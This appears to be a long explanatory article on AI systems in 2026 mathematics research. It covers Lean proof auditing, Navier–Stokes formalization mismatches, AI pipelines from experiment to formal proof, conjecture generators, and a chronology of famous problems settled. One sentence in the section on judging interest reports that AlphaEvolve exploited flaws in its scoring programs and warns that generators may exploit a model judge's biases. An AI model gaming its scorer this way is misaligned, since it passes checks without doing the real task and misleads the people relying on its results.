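To bound the first m derivatives of φ, the prose proof assumes bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, which make the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Taking m derivatives loses m powers and the division loses one more, so the waves then shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. Their sum is finite because any power above 2 is enough when summing over pairs of whole numbers.

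The Lean proof assumes bounds on m + 5 derivatives, which leaves 4 powers. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker, because it assumes more about F to reach the same kind of conclusion. Lean has not checked the estimate in the paper, but this does not affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof of that theorem works with the weaker lemma.

The second mismatch occurs in the proof that two solutions with the same force and the same starting flow must be identical. One step bounds an effect of the pressure. In the prose proof, this bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two flows, while in the Lean proof it also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. Neither bound follows easily from the other. The arguments for them also differ, and the Lean version avoids a theorem that the prose proof takes from the literature.

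Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the prose proof is wrong, but they found that it has not been checked in the way people might assume, and their examples support this. They want it to go through ordinary peer review. The mismatches don't affect whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the stronger version of Lemma 8.6 in another paper needs to check it or find someone who has. Bastounis and colleagues expect more mismatches in this proof and in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, though they have examined the Euler proof only briefly. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

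They also make a broader argument that is less convincing as a practical warning. They prove that no program can decide, for every possible text, whether a phrase such as "the least n for which this equation has no solution" refers to anything, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. They conclude that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. But a particular paper can still be translated faithfully, just as people can prove that a particular program stops even though the halting problem is unsolvable in general.

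### How an outsider can audit a formal proof

You can check a formal proof without understanding its argument. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger checks when the code might be misleading, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. It describes a series of checks, each of which adds to the protection of the one before:

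| Check | What it adds | What you still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build the project and look for errors or warnings | Confirms that the theorem follows from the files it imports | The authors of those files |
| Run `#print axioms` | Finds extra axioms, and any `sorry` in the lemmas the theorem uses | That the authors have not tampered with Lean |
| Run `lean4checker` | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that bypassed it | That the code has not attacked your computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
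| Run `comparator` | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with a statement you supply | Your own statement, Lean's logic, the kernel and the isolation |

The last check needs a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement without the AI system's proof. A person writes this file or at least reads it carefully. The tool accepts the submitted proof only if it proves exactly that statement. A user on the Lean community's Zulip chat suggested publishing ready-made challenge files that use only Mathlib, so that everyone who claims to have solved an open problem must prove the same clear statement.

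Lean can speed up a long calculation by compiling it into an ordinary program and trusting the output. This adds an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. The stronger checkers, `lean4checker` and `comparator`, can't check a proof that uses this shortcut, so its author would have to replace the shortcut with steps that the kernel can check.

OpenAI's repository includes instructions for using `comparator` on its Navier–Stokes theorems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that on 17 September, nine days after the announcement, Santibañez-Leal reported having rebuilt the project, replayed its proofs and audited its axioms. The audit left out a corollary. Liu puts the Lean code at about 230,000 lines, so an outsider can complete these steps much faster than anyone could read the proof.

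Someone still has to read the theorem's statement and every definition that affects its meaning, though this can be surprisingly little text. Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Compass, a tool that finds it. The tool collects the statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only inside a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof.

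The tool cut the list from 227 items to 14 for the theorem that a formal construction of Brownian motion (a mathematical model of random movement) has the required properties. It cut the list from 1,963 items to 5 for Carleson's theorem about adding up waves. It helped much less with a project about digital signatures, where it removed only 27% of the items on average, because most were definitions. These counts don't measure how long the reading takes, and a reader who checks only the remaining items is trusting that Mathlib's definitions are right.

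Lean Compass would not have flagged the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found. Lemma 8.6 is a step in the proof, so its exact form cannot change what the main theorem means. To find out whether Lean has checked a particular lemma in a paper, you have to find the corresponding Lean lemma and compare the two.

Several groups are trying to automate part of the reading. *ProofVMM* (2026), a proposal for grading Lean projects, lists systems that translate a formal statement back into ordinary language to check whether its meaning has changed. Other systems test whether two formal statements of the same problem imply each other. These methods can catch careless mistakes, but a model may repeat its misunderstanding when it translates back, and two formal versions can share the same error. *ProofVMM* also warns that counting proved theorems can be misleading, because some proofs work only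 for one fixed constant and some lemmas contribute nothing to the main result.

### Judging a whole research claim

Jiang and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence for judging claims like OpenAI's. They distinguish claims to have solved an open problem from scores on a set of test theorems, additions to an existing code library, and projects to formalize known mathematics. A kernel's acceptance matters for all of these, but a claim about an open problem needs the most evidence besides. Here is how their list applies to the forced Navier–Stokes proof:

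| Kind of evidence | The forced Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the intended problem | OpenAI presents the Lean theorems as C and D of the official problem; critics object that C and D allow a force |
| Correctness, and how much the checks cover | Lean covers the theorems but not every lemma in the prose proof |
| Methods and resources | OpenAI reported about 10,000 agents, 88 hours of search and 17 more hours for the Lean proof |
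| Available files and reproducibility | The Lean files are public, but the model that found the proof is not |
| Human contribution | OpenAI's staff chose the problem and had Codex pass useful ideas between groups of agents |
| Originality, importance and outside review | Mathematicians considered the forced version easier and less interesting than the unforced one |

Jiang and colleagues also distinguish three senses of reproducing a result. The first is rebuilding the Lean files, which confirms that the kernel accepts them. Santibañez-Leal reported doing this. The second is rerunning the search, which would show whether the system finds a proof again or was lucky the first time. Only OpenAI could do that at the time, because the search used an internal model. The third is reconstructing the argument independently, which means understanding the ideas well enough to work out the proof again.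 A successful Lean build is no evidence that anyone has done so.

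## Can one system experiment, conjecture and prove?

Most of the systems described so far cover one or two stages of the research loop. Two teams have combined such systems into pipelines that start with an experiment or a literature search and end with a proof in Lean. In both cases, people had already posed the question.

### Kakeya sets: from a program to a Lean proof

The first chain uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which replaces every result with its remainder on division by p. A point in three dimensions is a triple (x, y, z) of numbers from 0 to p − 1, so there are p³ points. A line consists of the p points you reach by taking 0, 1, 2, …, p − 1 equal steps from a starting point. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make such a set as small as possible. In two dimensions, mathematicians know the exact minimum size, which for p = 5 is 17 of the 25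 points. In three dimensions, the best earlier construction had p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, plus an error of order p.

Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for programs that build a Kakeya set for any p, and scored them on many large primes at once. One program works for all primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Let g = (p − 1)/4, and call a number a square if it is the remainder of a square number (for p = 5 the squares are 0, 1 and 4). The set then has three parts:

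- all points for which x² + g + y + z and x² + g + y − z are both squares
- the points with x = 0 for which y + z² is a square
- the points with x = 0 and z = 0

The set works because it contains a line in every direction. If x grows by 1 at each step while y and z grow by a and b, the line can start at x = 0, y = (a² + b²)/4 − g and z = ab/2. Along this line, the two expressions in the first part equal the squares (x + (a + b)/2)² and (x + (a − b)/2)², so the whole line lies in the set. The other two parts supply the directions in which x does not change.

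Counting the points is harder because the parts overlap. Gemini Deep Think, Google DeepMind's reasoning system, took the program and produced a proof with an exact formula for the size:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5 this gives 53. A direct count also gives 53, with 9 points for each of the four nonzero values of x and 17 for x = 0. The team made similar comparisons for several primes to gain some confidence in Deep Think's proofs. To be certain of one proof, they had AlphaProof translate it into Lean.

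| Stage | What it passed on | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program that builds a set for every suitable p | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring program |
| Deep Think | A prose proof and a formula for the size | Compared the formula with computed sizes |
| AlphaProof | A Lean proof | Decided which proof to formalize |

The improvement is small, since the two largest terms are unchanged and only the error of order p is different. The chain also depended on an easy proof, which needed long but fairly elementary counting and only facts already in Mathlib.

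In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 points, plus an error of order p^1.5. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. The mathematicians therefore checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The four-dimensional set turned out to be close to a published one that the team had not given to AlphaEvolve.

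People contributed more to the related problem of Nikodym sets. In such a set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions used surfaces too complicated for Deep Think to analyze. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a random choice, and got a better bound than AlphaEvolve's.

In another experiment, on planes with q² points where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. After the researchers told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without saying how, it found several ways to do so.

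### Anderson's question: from a literature search to 19,000 lines of Lean

Ju and colleagues built the second chain from Rethlas, which writes and checks prose proofs, and Archon, which translates them into Lean. They gave it a question that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014.

The question concerns rings, which are systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the whole numbers. An ideal is a part of a ring, such as the multiples of 6, that is closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring. Each ring here has one largest ideal m, not counting the ring itself. In the ring of power series in x, m consists of the multiples of x, and its k-th power mᵏ consists of the multiples of xᵏ. Elements of mᵏ for large k are treated as close to zero.

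The ring is weakly quasi-complete if, for any decreasing sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … with intersection 0, every power mᵏ contains some Aₙ. It is quasi-complete if, for any decreasing sequence of ideals with intersection I, every I + mᵏ contains some Aₙ. Anderson asked whether the weak property implies the strong one.

The researchers told Rethlas to consider both answers. It found a counterexample in about 45 minutes:

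1. **Reformulation.** Treating every element of I as zero turns a sequence with common part I into one with common part 0. Rethlas therefore looked for a weakly quasi-complete ring that loses this property when some of its elements are set to zero.
2. **Search.** A query to the theorem search engine Matlas led to papers about rings and their completions. A completion fills the gaps in a ring much as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions.
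3. **Three plans.** Rethlas drafted plans A, B and C. Plans A and C failed, but while working on them it came across a theorem by Jensen. Under mild conditions, the theorem describes exactly which rings are completions of a useful kind of ring with unique factorization.
4. **Plan D.** Rethlas sharpened plan B into a new plan, using power series in x, y and z with the rule x² = yz. In this ring, T, the same element factors both as x · x and as y · z, so factorization is not unique. Jensen's theorem nevertheless supplies a weakly quasi-complete ring A with unique factorization whose completion is T. Because of this mismatch, T has an ideal Q that no single element generates, while a single element a generates the part of Q inside A. Setting a to zero destroys weak quasi-completeness.
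5. **Check.** Rethlas wrote out the details, and its verification agent accepted the proof.

The decisive step was finding Jensen's theorem, which Ju and colleagues say is hard to find without expertise in the area and does not look related at first.

Archon then worked for about 80 hours. One of its agents writes Lean, and another plans the work from a fresh context, because the team had noticed that agents give up sooner once their context fills with failed attempts. The result has about 19,000 lines in 42 files and includes key results from six papers. The first attempt at Jensen's construction assumed that certain sets were countable, which the standard axioms do not guarantee. Archon found the mistake itself and rebuilt the construction over several sessions. Another lemma relied on a theory missing from Mathlib, so Archon proved it another way.

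The work used most of a week's allowance on three $200-a-month subscriptions. Ju and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several months to write as much Lean. Their estimate probably overstates the saving, since they also describe Archon's proofs as wordy.

During the formalization, the only human help was downloading paywalled papers. People also reviewed the simplified formal statement that `comparator` used to check the theorem.

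The team tested whether mathematical advice would have helped by running two copies of Archon from a point where three lemmas remained. One copy received a proof sketch from a person and finished in 2 hours and 12 minutes, while the other worked alone and took 3 hours and 43 minutes. The first copy did not follow the suggested route, but it used some of the intermediate results. This is a single comparison, so part of the difference may be chance.

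### Experiments inside a proof attempt

An agent with a programming tool can test a claim before trying to prove it. Suppose it suspects that a whole number n above 1 divides 2ⁿ − 2 exactly when n is prime. The claim holds for every n up to 340, but this program looks further:

```
for n in range(2, 1000):
    if (2**n - 2) % n == 0 and not is_prime(n):
        print(n)
```

It prints 341, 561 and 645, so the claim is false. The agent can then study the first counterexample, 341 = 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1023 = 3 × 341, the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps modulo 341, which is why 341 passes the test despite being composite. The agent should now drop the false half of the claim and prove the other half, that every prime n divides 2ⁿ − 2.

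When Rethlas is stuck, it builds a small example to see how the assumptions are used, and when a claim looks fragile, it looks for a counterexample. These experiments don't have to involve running code. In the problem about cocharacters, Rethlas searched for a counterexample and found none, then worked through a simple group in which the statement held. It then gave up on a disproof and drafted two plans for a proof. It abandoned one because a step might have contained a gap, and completed the other using what it had learned from the simple group.

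Experiments can also change the statement being proved. Mathematicians gave Rethlas a tentative conjecture that a certain quantity is zero when the genus g of a curve is much larger than the rank r of an object on it. Rethlas proved this with one assumption fewer and replaced "much larger" with g ≥ r² + 1. When the mathematicians asked whether the condition on g could be dropped, Rethlas used work from a distant field to find a counterexample with g = 2 and r = 36.

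### How programs generate questions

Automatic conjecture generators try to take over the choice of question as well. The simplest ones vary known theorems. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, gave a language model 40 files from Mathlib and asked for similar but not identical theorem statements, without proofs. Each statement then went through three automatic tests:

1. Lean must be able to read it, which left 10,950 of 12,289 statements.
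2. A search command must fail to find it in Mathlib or among the earlier conjectures, which left 4,130.
3. A standard automatic tactic must fail to prove it, which left 3,776.

The surviving conjectures may still be false, or they may be well known, since a textbook theorem missing from Mathlib would pass the second test. For example, the team went on to prove that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open. (The interval from 0 to 1 that includes 0 but not 1 is a semi-open set.) Such theorems are useful as exercises for training provers, which was the main purpose. A similar loop in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) rediscovered a research-level theorem, although its authors call the statements "relatively natural to conjecture".

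*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to make existing problems harder. The first studies a problem and its solution, then uses Python to list cases, look for patterns and test bounds until it has a harder version. The second checks the new solution. The third scores the change from 1 to 5 and rejects anything below 3, including problems that only require more calculation. The researchers started from 100 problems, most of them from competitions and textbooks. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, solved 70% of the originals and 61% of the versions made with Gemini 3 Pro, but it did as well on the versions made with DeepSeek-Chat as on the originals. A mathematics student judged 126 of 127 new problems valid. Guo and colleagues say they did not fully assess novelty or elegance.

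MECA aims at research questions. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, have their agents develop a conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it, which they call mechanisms. Each mechanism records what it requires, what it proves, and what is still missing. One of their examples compares two optimization methods that start from the same point. Inside some region, the first method's curvature is at least μ and the two curvatures differ by at most ε. Subtracting the equations that define the two next points shows that

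distance between the next points ≤ (ε/μ) × length of the second method's step

This holds only if both next points stay inside the region, so MECA records that condition as the gap. Critic agents check each mechanism, and another agent attacks the conjecture without seeing the arguments for it. MECA keeps a conjecture only if the mechanisms prove a substantial part of it and leave one to three precise gaps.

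Long and colleagues tested MECA on 20 papers published after 2023. For each paper, they gave MECA seven older papers and had it guess the main result. An evaluator scored the closest guess out of 100, and MECA averaged 69, compared with 48 for a simpler system that drafts and revises. But the researchers chose the older papers to suit each hidden result, which makes the task easier than finding a direction unaided. Some of the results may also have been in the language model's training data.

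In a second test, the team gave 100 of MECA's conjectures to a separate proving system for five hours each. The proving system proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The team attributed 44 of the unresolved cases to real difficulty and 10 to flaws in the statement, such as a missing assumption. The test shows that most of the conjectures are precise and many are hard, but not whether mathematicians would want to know the answers.

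### Measuring whether a question is interesting

The difficulty of a mathematical question is a poor measure of how interesting it is. For example, nobody can determine with known methods whether the 10¹⁰⁰-th decimal digit of π is even, but the answer would teach us almost nothing. Early discovery programs relied on hand-written rules, sometimes hundreds of them, to decide what was interesting. Newer systems often use a language model to judge.

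*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared such judgments with people's. Sixty-three people with some college mathematics thought about competition problems for at least a minute each and rated how interesting and difficult each one was from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems. The study measured agreement by R², the share of variation in one set of ratings that another set accounts for. For interest, the R² between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The R² between two random halves of the human group was 0.72, so some models predicted the average human rating about as well as other people did.

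The models seem to find problems interesting for different reasons, though. For a typical person, ratings of interest and difficulty had an R² of 0.47, while for the reasoning models it was 0.9 or more, so a reasoning model's interest ratings mostly reflect how hard it judges a problem to be. The models' ratings also matched people's much less well on problems that models had written, where even the best model had an R² of only about 0.11. This is a serious weakness for a system that has to pick out its own best ideas. The study covers only school competition problems, so it provides little direct evidence about research questions.

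*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) tests an agent on research questions. The agent starts from one paper, follows citations in both directions, and builds a graph that records how each theorem changes the setting, assumptions or conclusion of an earlier one. It then proposes the next change. One starting paper proved that a property of the game Wythoff Nim survives if you relabel finitely many positions. An agent without the graph proposed a conjecture about relabeling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent with the graph combined the theorem with an older one and proposed that the property holds for any finite relabeling in a whole family of games.

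Three language models compared conjectures from both kinds of agent for 30 papers. Excluding ties, they preferred those from the agent with the graph 63% of the time. They favored its conjectures 66% of the time for significance but only 32% of the time for plausibility, so the more ambitious conjectures also seemed more likely to be false. The overall preference is statistically weak when the three judgments on each paper are counted as one (p = 0.13). A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures without knowing which agent had produced them, and also preferred the agent with the graph on 8 of the 12, but this is one person's taste on a small sample.

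Experts have found AI-generated questions more novel than important. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, told an agent that good problems show insight, connect different fields and are simple to state. It produced 665 problems in differential geometry. Many were new to experts, but Chen and Jiang call them "not so exciting" and note that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture. Their later agent, described in *Moonshine* (2026), started from the Jacobian conjecture, a classical statement about polynomial maps, and formulated a version for a class of neural networks. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty and generality.

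Proofs are easier to score than novelty or significance because Lean's kernel can check them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that novelty and significance have no such quick and exact check and still depend on human judgment. A generator trained to score well with a model judge might also learn to exploit the judge's biases, as AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in its scoring programs.

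*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) applies the mathematician Bryan Birch's criteria for a significant machine-assisted discovery to its own conjecture generator. Two of them are that the discovery should reveal a concrete mathematical structure and that it should be important enough to "spark new research". Experts can judge the first by reading the conjecture, but the second depends on what other mathematicians do with it, which may take years to find out.

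## Which famous problems have these systems solved, and how?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems that had been known for decades, one of them since 1859. Most of the dates and names in the table come from the chronology in Liu's notes.

| Date (2026) | Problem | Who, with which model | Answer | Check | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distances | OpenAI, internal model | Counterexample | Nine mathematicians read it | Checked and explained the argument |
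| 19–20 July | Jacobian conjecture | Levent Alpöge, Claude Fable 5 | Counterexample | Short calculation; the proof assistant Isabelle | Chose the problem and prompted the model |
| 1 August | Ten open problems | OpenAI, early Astra | Proofs and counterexamples | Lean, for all ten | Chose the problems, helped write the papers |
| 12 August | Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, Claude | Construction | Counting matches between rows | Built the matrices with Claude's help |
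| 23 August | Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Alpöge, internal Claude | Construction | Lean | Directed the model |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI, internal model | Proof of breakdown | Lean | Chose the problem, passed ideas between agents |
| October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI, internal model | Proof | The November proof implies it | Posed the question |
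| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI, internal model | Proof | Lean | Posed the question in 1991 |
| 26 October | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI | Proof | Lean; five outside experts | Built the theory it relies on |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, unreleased Anthropic model | Proof | Lean; expert readers | Built the research system |
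| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, Claude | Proof | Lean and several independent checkers | Steered the search |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes without a force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, heavy AI assistance | Proof of breakdown | Lean library; numerical part unpublished | Directed the work |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Proof | Lean, for both proofs | Posed the question in the 1970s |

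### Unit distances

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and his best examples came from square grids. Two points of a whole-number grid differ by a vector (a, b) of length √(a² + b²). Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 such vectors of length √65, counting changes of sign and order. Every point far from the edge therefore has 16 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid turns the distance into 1.

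The number 16 comes from factoring the primes 5 and 13 into (2 + i)(2 − i) and (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), where i² = −1. Each vector corresponds to choosing one factor from each pair and one of four rotations, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 choices. Including 17 as well gives 32 vectors of length √1105. Each new prime of this type doubles the number of neighbors but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be much larger. As a result, the number of neighbors grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the number of neighboring pairs is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

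The OpenAI model disproved this in May with number systems much larger than the one built from i. In some of them, a single prime splits into d pairs of factors, which gives 2^d choices. You can then increase d while keeping the same few small primes. But larger systems also need more points, and in most families the number of points grows too fast. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to obtain infinite families in which it grows slowly enough.

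For illustration, if the system for d had n = 1,000^d points, each with 2^d neighbors, then each point would have about n^0.1 neighbors, since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰. The conjecture excluded growth by a fixed power of n. The points have many coordinates, but keeping a single complex coordinate puts them in the plane. Neighbors stay the same distance apart because the chosen vectors have the same length in every coordinate.

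Alon and eight colleagues checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five follow-up papers in which other mathematicians used the idea. One disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which concerns how few different sums and products a finite set can have.

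### A counterexample that fits in a post

On 10 July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model available to the public, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about fifty years old. Under the conjecture, any network without a bridge, meaning a link whose removal would disconnect part of the network, has a collection of loops that passes over every link exactly twice. For example, the loops around the six faces of a cube cover each edge twice. The prompt asked the model to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and it produced the proof after one.

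Nine days later Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and Harvard, was using Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs. The one-variable case is easy because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line, which never sends two inputs to the same output. With more variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. It measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the original, so the original never sends two points to the same point.

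The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z to three others. These lines of Python define it and compute its determinant:

```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
u = 1 + x*y
F = Matrix([u**3*z + y**2*u*(3*u + 1),
            y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(3*u + 1),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The program prints −2, a nonzero constant. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, u is −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

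Alpöge announced the result on X in a sentence that Monash Lens used as a title, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Within a day, others had confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, though the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand. The counterexample refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three upward, because you can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. According to Liu, experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

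### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, which an internal version of its model Astra had found. They covered geometry, group theory, coding, cryptography and the theory of computation. Two of them can be stated with little preparation:

- **Ehrhart's volume conjecture.** Take a convex shape whose center of mass is a whole-number point and which has no other such point in its interior. In the plane its area is at most 4.5, and the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reaches that. OpenAI's result gives the largest possible volume in every dimension.
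- **Multicolor Ramsey numbers.** Ordinary Ramsey numbers sort pairs of people into acquaintances and strangers. If there are k kinds of relationship instead of two, how many people must there be before some three share the same kind? The new result shows that the number grows faster than exponentially in k.

OpenAI says that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of its Sol model, or about $200 a problem. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it formalized each argument in Lean. The figure excludes this later work, the cost of building Astra and the failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the team had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each.

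Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable 5, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and the model solved five of them within a day. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one problem, Ehrhart's conjecture. An existing model could therefore have solved half of the list if somebody had asked it the right questions. But anyone who repeats such an experiment already knows that AI can solve every problem on the list, which OpenAI's team did not know when it started.

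On 23 August Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript, written by an internal version of Claude under his direction, that answers a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. The surface of an ordinary ball can be given complex-number coordinates that fit together smoothly where they overlap. Hopf asked whether the six-dimensional sphere can too, and the manuscript constructs a family of ways to do it. Boris Alexeev formalized the proof in Lean.

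### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

OpenAI's proof of 8 September concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force. An equation with one unknown shows why the force matters and why it does not make the problem trivial. Suppose a speed v changes at the rate −v + f, where f is a force, and you want v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. You can solve for the force that produces this, but that force also becomes infinite, so the example is trivial. If the rate is v² + f instead, the same v needs no force, because the speed drives its own growth. The fluid equations contain both types of term. Viscosity damps the motion, and the flow's action on itself can amplify it. The proof has to construct a flow that amplifies itself strongly enough that the force needed to steer it stays smooth up to the moment of breakdown.

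Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this approach, known as forcing, before the AI systems used it. Córdoba said he was "a little bit in shock" at the news (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, 2026). OpenAI's search used up to 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. Groups of agents passed ideas to one another, which OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups" (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026).

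The official wording of the Millennium problem allows a force, but mathematicians cared more about the unforced case. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for that case on 20 November. It includes a Lean library and also has a numerical part, which they had not released when Liu wrote later that month.

### October: waves, particles and a partial Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October included several major results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can concentrate when you average over time as well as space. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. The theorem implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture says that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must have full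 dimension, even if it has zero volume. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The release also included a proof of one half of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven Millennium problems. Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and they calculate with it successfully, but nobody had shown that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's proof shows that it does. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above some fixed positive amount. Five outside experts accepted the existence proof in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also calls for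 fuller credit to the human work behind the proof.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, from the same release, is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, while a quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that all their real parts be below some fixed number less than 1. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Terence Tao called the result the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years" and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. The full proof came the following month.

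In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions about a long string of random data, a quantum computer cannot answer on most inputs by reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer would. An exponential saving of this type therefore needs structured data, such as the data used by the famous quantum algorithm for factoring.

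### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis has an equivalent form about prime numbers. Go through the numbers up to X, and whenever you meet a power of a prime p, add the natural logarithm of p. Up to 10 the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is

log 2 + log 3 + log 2 + log 5 + log 7 + log 2 + log 3 = log 2520 ≈ 7.83

The total is always roughly X. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the total never differs from X by much more than √X, which is about 3.2 for X = 10. The difference can exceed √X by a logarithmic factor, but not by a power of X.

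A version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems has been a theorem since the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simple proof. To show that a curve has few points, he built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 50 times over at each point, there can be at most 20 points. Counting repeats requires derivatives. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3 because both the polynomial and its slope are zero there. Whole numbers have no slope, so the method stalled when people tried to use it for the ordinary primes.

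*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's short note on what happened next. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about a determinant in Stepanov's style, to 16 November. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search toward a real setting that resembled it. There they looked at theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function attached to one group of matrices into a function attached to another. Each successive lift would play the part of one more repeated zero. For the sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge writes that by then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

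Earlier attempts show that the steering made some difference. Anthropic had set Claude to work on the hypothesis in the summer, and it produced a related result but no proof. The number theorist who blogs at Persiflage thinks Alpöge is unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on the blog, supposes that skill plays a part alongside better models and more computing, but leaves open how much each contributes. Nobody outside Anthropic had the means to separate these factors, and this proof was not an experiment designed to do so.

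### Checking 17 million lines

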